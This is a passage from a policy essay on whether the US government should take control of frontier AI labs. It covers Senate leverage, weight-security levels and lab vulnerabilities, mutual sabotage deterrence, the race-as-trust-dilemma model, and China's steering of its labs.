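The Democrats will find it harder to pass laws than to ask questions. They are four votes short of the 60 they normally need to end debate in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate if every member voted. A ban on AI-aided mass surveillance, like the one in Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, therefore needs either many Republican votes or Trump's signature.

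The defence bill is a more promising route, because Congress passes one every year and presidents rarely veto it. Slotkin hopes it will address AI contracts, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would give staff confidential and anonymous ways to report misuse of military AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. A bipartisan Senate bill from October would have the Pentagon set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

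Democrats will also have leverage because the administration needs Congress to renew Section 702, the law behind much of the government's warrantless foreign intelligence surveillance. It lapsed on 12 June after Congress failed to agree on renewing it. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that agencies can probably continue under existing certifications until March 2027. The new majority could refuse to renew the law unless it also required a warrant before agencies bought Americans' location and browsing data. The House passed a ban on such purchases in 2024 with votes from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. If that ban were in force, the order in the test case would be illegal whoever owned the lab.

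## Would state control protect the models, and how would China respond?

The checks on domestic surveillance would not bind a foreign government that had its own copy of the model. Aschenbrenner thought the risk of theft alone justified a state project. It might well make theft harder, but Beijing would notice and respond, possibly in ways that left the United States less secure.

### What it takes to keep the weights

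Specialists often grade AI labs' security on a scale that Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published in 2024. Level 3 should stop criminals, terrorists and rogue employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the world's best hacking agencies, and Level 5 should stop even their top-priority ones. A model that could decide a war would almost certainly need Level 5.

At Level 5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network. Engineers disable most communication at the hardware level and inspect devices routinely. They also guard against *side-channel attacks*, in which a spy works out secrets from a machine's power use, sound or radio emissions. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, who wrote *America's Superintelligence Project*, saw a demonstration of an attack that reconstructs the structure of a small AI model from its hardware's power use alone.

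The Harrises spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former spies and former special forces soldiers. One expert who works with the labs estimated that Level 4 would take 18 months to two years and a massive investment. Level 5 would almost certainly require new data centres. At that pace, a programme started today would reach Level 4 in the second half of 2028, though the labs have presumably made some progress since the interviews.

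According to the interviews, the labs were far from either level. A former OpenAI researcher knew of two flaws that together would have let someone reach the weights of the company's most valuable model and copy them undetected. He said managers knew about both but left them unfixed for months. Thieves don't always need the weights. Researchers thought a single idea about training methods could make a rival's training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

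Data centres are also easy to damage. One former special forces soldier thought an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a key part of a $2 billion site, and the site's head of security expected repairs to take at least six months. Protecting against this attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Sabotage can help a thief too, because a lab that loses its secure site has to stop work or move to a less secure one.

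The supply chain will take longer to fix, and a government that seized every American lab would still depend on foreign suppliers. AI servers contain a small controller chip that monitors temperature and power even when the main machine is off. It has privileged access to the rest of the server, and one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's supply. Most American transformer substations contain Chinese parts. In early 2025 nearly all packaging of AI chips, the step that joins processors to memory, took place in Taiwan. A plant due to open in Arizona in 2028 will add only about a tenth of the packaging capacity that the chip manufacturer TSMC is aiming for by then.

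Outsiders can't check much of this, because the sources are anonymous and the published text is heavily redacted. The claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab is a judgement by insiders and former officials, and the Harrises say they have no specific information about which Chinese companies received the stolen secrets. The evidence that the labs were vulnerable is more detailed than the evidence of Chinese theft, and it is enough to justify better security.

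### What only the government can supply

Labs and cloud providers can fix many of these weaknesses themselves, but they don't know everything foreign agencies can do. US intelligence agencies know much more, and many of the standard defences against side-channel attacks are classified. *America's Superintelligence Project* recommends that the National Security Agency work directly with every lab, and that the government share regular warnings about current threats. Agencies would also help design data centres and chips, because some protections can't be added later.

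*Vetting* is a more mixed case. A senior researcher estimated that well over half of frontier lab researchers were born abroad, and that a fairly high proportion were Chinese nationals. Intelligence officials say China pressures such people, as well as American citizens with family in China, through their relatives, for example by threatening a brother's permission to travel or a mother's medicine. A lab can't easily investigate such pressure, and strict vetting would exclude some of the people it most needs. Strict vetting could also treat Americans as suspects because of where their relatives live, and the Harrises expect it to face constitutional obstacles.

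The government isn't necessarily better at running background checks. Several specialists said that the process for Top Secret clearances was slow and missed even public information, and the Harrises think private firms could do the checks faster and better. The state would still have to provide its own records and give labs the legal authority to hire and dismiss people based on the results. The government has already cleared Anthropic for classified work without owning the company.

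*Counter-intelligence* is much more clearly a job for the state. A company can search its own network for intruders, but it can't lawfully break into a foreign agency's computers to find out what that agency is planning. The operators the Harrises interviewed agreed that defence alone would fail, and that any national project would have to disrupt its adversaries from the first day. Similarly, for *physical defence*, a cloud provider can hire guards and build far from cities, but only a government can defend a site against missiles or threaten to retaliate.

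An agency can do all of this for a private lab. Even the Harrises, who support a national project, found that most of the specialists they asked didn't think the government would run one well from day to day. They suggest a public-private partnership in which officials supervise the work at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

The better argument for state control is that labs may have too little incentive to improve security. A lab that slows down to do so may lose to one that doesn't, and a former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company expected only a minor penalty for poor security. Regulation could change that by imposing the same rules on every lab. A state project would also be under pressure to hurry if its purpose was to beat China, and state control doesn't guarantee secrecy. The Manhattan Project leaked key information to the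 Soviet Union despite army security.

### One fortress or several?

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money for each. Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought accept that its model weights would probably be harder to steal, other things being equal. But China would have much more reason to attack the only American project than one lab among several, and it might attack earlier, before the defences were ready. Some risks also grow with the number of people and buildings, so a very large project could have more weak points than several smaller labs.

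Hadshar and Davidson expect centralisation to work better against criminals and small states than against China. Criminals may give up if the weights become too hard to steal, while China has the resources to keep trying and would want the weights more than before. They also see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several labs, or require the labs to protect themselves, though they say they aren't security experts.

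The practical difficulty would be cost. One former cyber operative called a single ultra-secure AI cluster a "mega-project", and nobody has built one of that size. Five clusters would need more specialised equipment and cleared staff than one. But if all American frontier AI depended on one site, a single successful attack could stop it. The government could compromise by building one or two highly secure sites and letting several labs rent space there for their most dangerous models.

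### Would China sabotage an American project?

The United States couldn't hide a superintelligence project. Everyone the Harrises asked agreed that its energy use would reveal it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a rival that detected such a bid for dominance would try to sabotage it. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

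They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A threatened state could begin by secretly corrupting training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every state expected this, none would try to seize a monopoly on superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing how states are likely to behave, not calling for attacks. They also consider it implausible that an AI project could be secure against a superpower, which weakens the case for hiding one behind military security.

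Critics have found problems with the comparison to nuclear weapons. A nuclear power can wait to be attacked before retaliating, but sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds. States would therefore need to know how close their rivals were to success, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder to observe than the theory assumes. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not a better training method. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, the theory also assumes that sabotage at some recognisable stage would prevent superintelligence.

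A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible without nuclear weapons. The Harrises' $20,000 attack suggests that damaging one site could be quite easy, but stopping a country with many data centres would be much harder.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that either country could pull decisively ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most plausible route to dominance is AI that does its own research without human help. In that case, a lead of a few months could grow very quickly.

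Open war seems less likely than covert sabotage. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless computing, because many leaders still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But leaders might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

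A perfectly secure American project could be more dangerous to build than a less secure one, at least if China believed the project would decide who ruled the world. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence by sabotage generally works only when projects are secure enough to keep out criminals but open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt. Level 5 security would keep those states out too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain.

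A private lab that approached superintelligence would also worry Beijing, and Chinese analysts already see American labs as part of a national security system. Nationalisation would confirm that view and might make the new project a more obvious target. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests making the American AI industry more resilient instead of entering an all-out race. Several labs at scattered sites would probably suit that strategy better than one heavily guarded site.

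### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke, who also co-wrote the soft nationalisation thesis, and Gideon Futerman of Oxford make a broader case against a race. They argue that racing is extremely dangerous if its supporters are right that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this.

An American project would face a dilemma. If Chinese spies could get in, China would keep pace by copying the work, but if security kept them out, China might attack before the project finished. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand what was at stake, couldn't detect the project, or thought it had a good chance of winning. In the first case, the United States would have no one to race. The second is unlikely, and in the third, the race would be close and leave no time for safety work.

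Even the country that won the race might lose control of its AI. Only very sudden progress would give one country a decisive advantage, because slower progress would let others catch up or intervene. But sudden progress would also leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. If the winner did keep control, the few people in charge could become powerful enough to threaten democracy at home.

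Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative numbers, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p. Its expected results are:

Hold back: 10p

Race: 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = p + 1

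Holding back is better when 10p > p + 1, or when p is above 1/9 (about 11%). With numbers like these, even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to examine why self-interest might lead countries to a moratorium.

The result depends heavily on the payoff for winning alone. If that payoff is 12 instead of 2, racing is better whatever China does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks that America could control superintelligence and remain a democracy might well choose 12, while someone who expects war or loss of control would choose a number below 10. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how dangerous victory would be, which game theory can't settle.

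Katzke and Futerman also assume that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would make inspections less intrusive. That assumption looks less convincing now, because the OpenAI models in the British security tests were general-purpose, and labs rent the same kinds of data centres to train models and to serve customers. Inspectors might therefore need to see a great deal of commercially and militarily sensitive work. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would be harder if training were spread across many sites or needed fewer chips.

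Distrust is the other obstacle. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that none of the national security professionals interviewed took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, partly because Russia had violated a missile treaty for years. The Harrises would consider an agreement if chips could report on their own use and be shut down remotely, but they expected this to take years to develop. Katzke and Futerman would start with satellites, auditors and whistleblowers. These could spot a huge new data centre but would be less useful for detecting a secret change in how an existing one was used.

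It is also uncertain whether China is racing. Rendall and his co-authors think it doesn't yet appear to be. The Harrises disagree, citing a Chinese plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, which they value at $275 billion after adjusting for lower prices in China. That is less than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested in 2025 alone, so the plan is large but doesn't prove that China is making an all-out effort to overtake the United States.

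### How China steers its labs

China hasn't nationalised its leading labs either. According to The Cairo Review, it steers private companies in several ways:

- The Communist Party and local officials give companies guidance, which can become direct instructions in a crisis.
- Labs have to file or register their models, and regulators can review their cybersecurity and use of data.
- State-owned companies are building large computing centres, and the government can influence who gets to use them.
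- Government purchasing rewards products that fit national plans, such as the use of AI in industry and public services.

By early 2025, the Chinese state was reportedly protecting the knowledge of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known labs, and influencing who could invest in it, even though the state didn't own the company. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites reports that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports because they knew trade secrets or possibly state secrets. Local governments reportedly phoned headhunters and told them to stop recruiting its staff. Investors who wanted to meet the company reportedly had to go through the provincial party committee first.

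Private owners still take the profits from China's AI labs, and the labs make many of the decisions about what to build. They also compete for engineers and customers, and many publish their model weights, so protecting them from theft matters less. The state has the final say over military uses, but The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the military industry. By contrast, Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency.

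Beijing has little need to seize a lab, because it can already get most of what it wants by other means. A takeover could also drive away researchers and slow new products. It might reconsider if an indispensable lab defied it, if a model caused a disaster, or if a crisis over Taiwan cut off computing power. Even then, it would probably begin with tighter licences, compulsory access and a stronger party presence in the company.

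An American takeover could change that calculation. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing might consider harder measures if American labs crossed a dangerous threshold while China depended on private companies with different priorities. Hadshar and Davidson expect that centralisation in the United States might prompt China to centralise too, and perhaps to blockade Taiwan to slow the American project. China could probably combine its labs faster than Washington could, so the American lead might shrink.

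Too much state guidance could make China's labs cautious and bureaucratic, and strict travel controls might discourage talented people from joining them. Washington has intervened less often than Beijing but more abruptly, as it did with Fable 5. The Cairo Review predicts that such episodes will push foreign customers towards Chinese open models, which the American government can't switch off.

### Which protections require ownership?

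| Protection | Who has to provide it | Does the state need to own the lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing known flaws in software and buildings | Labs and cloud providers | No |
| Warnings about foreign spies and hackers | Intelligence agencies | No |
| Vetting staff | Labs, with government records and legal authority | No |
| Trusted chips and electrical parts | Manufacturers, probably with government purchase guarantees | No |
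| Operations against foreign spies | Intelligence agencies | No |
| Defence against missiles, and the threat of retaliation | The military | No |
| The same security rules for every lab | Congress and a regulator | No |
| Keeping a valuable model completely offline | The lab, if someone replaces the lost sales | Not strictly, but ownership would help |

State ownership would help most with a model that was too dangerous to sell. Level 5's isolated network is hard to combine with serving millions of customers over the internet. A private lab could keep such a model offline for a while, but its investors and creditors would want it to earn money. A state-owned lab could keep it offline for years if Congress kept funding the lab. The government could also contract a private lab to do the same, or take custody of the model without taking over the rest of the company.
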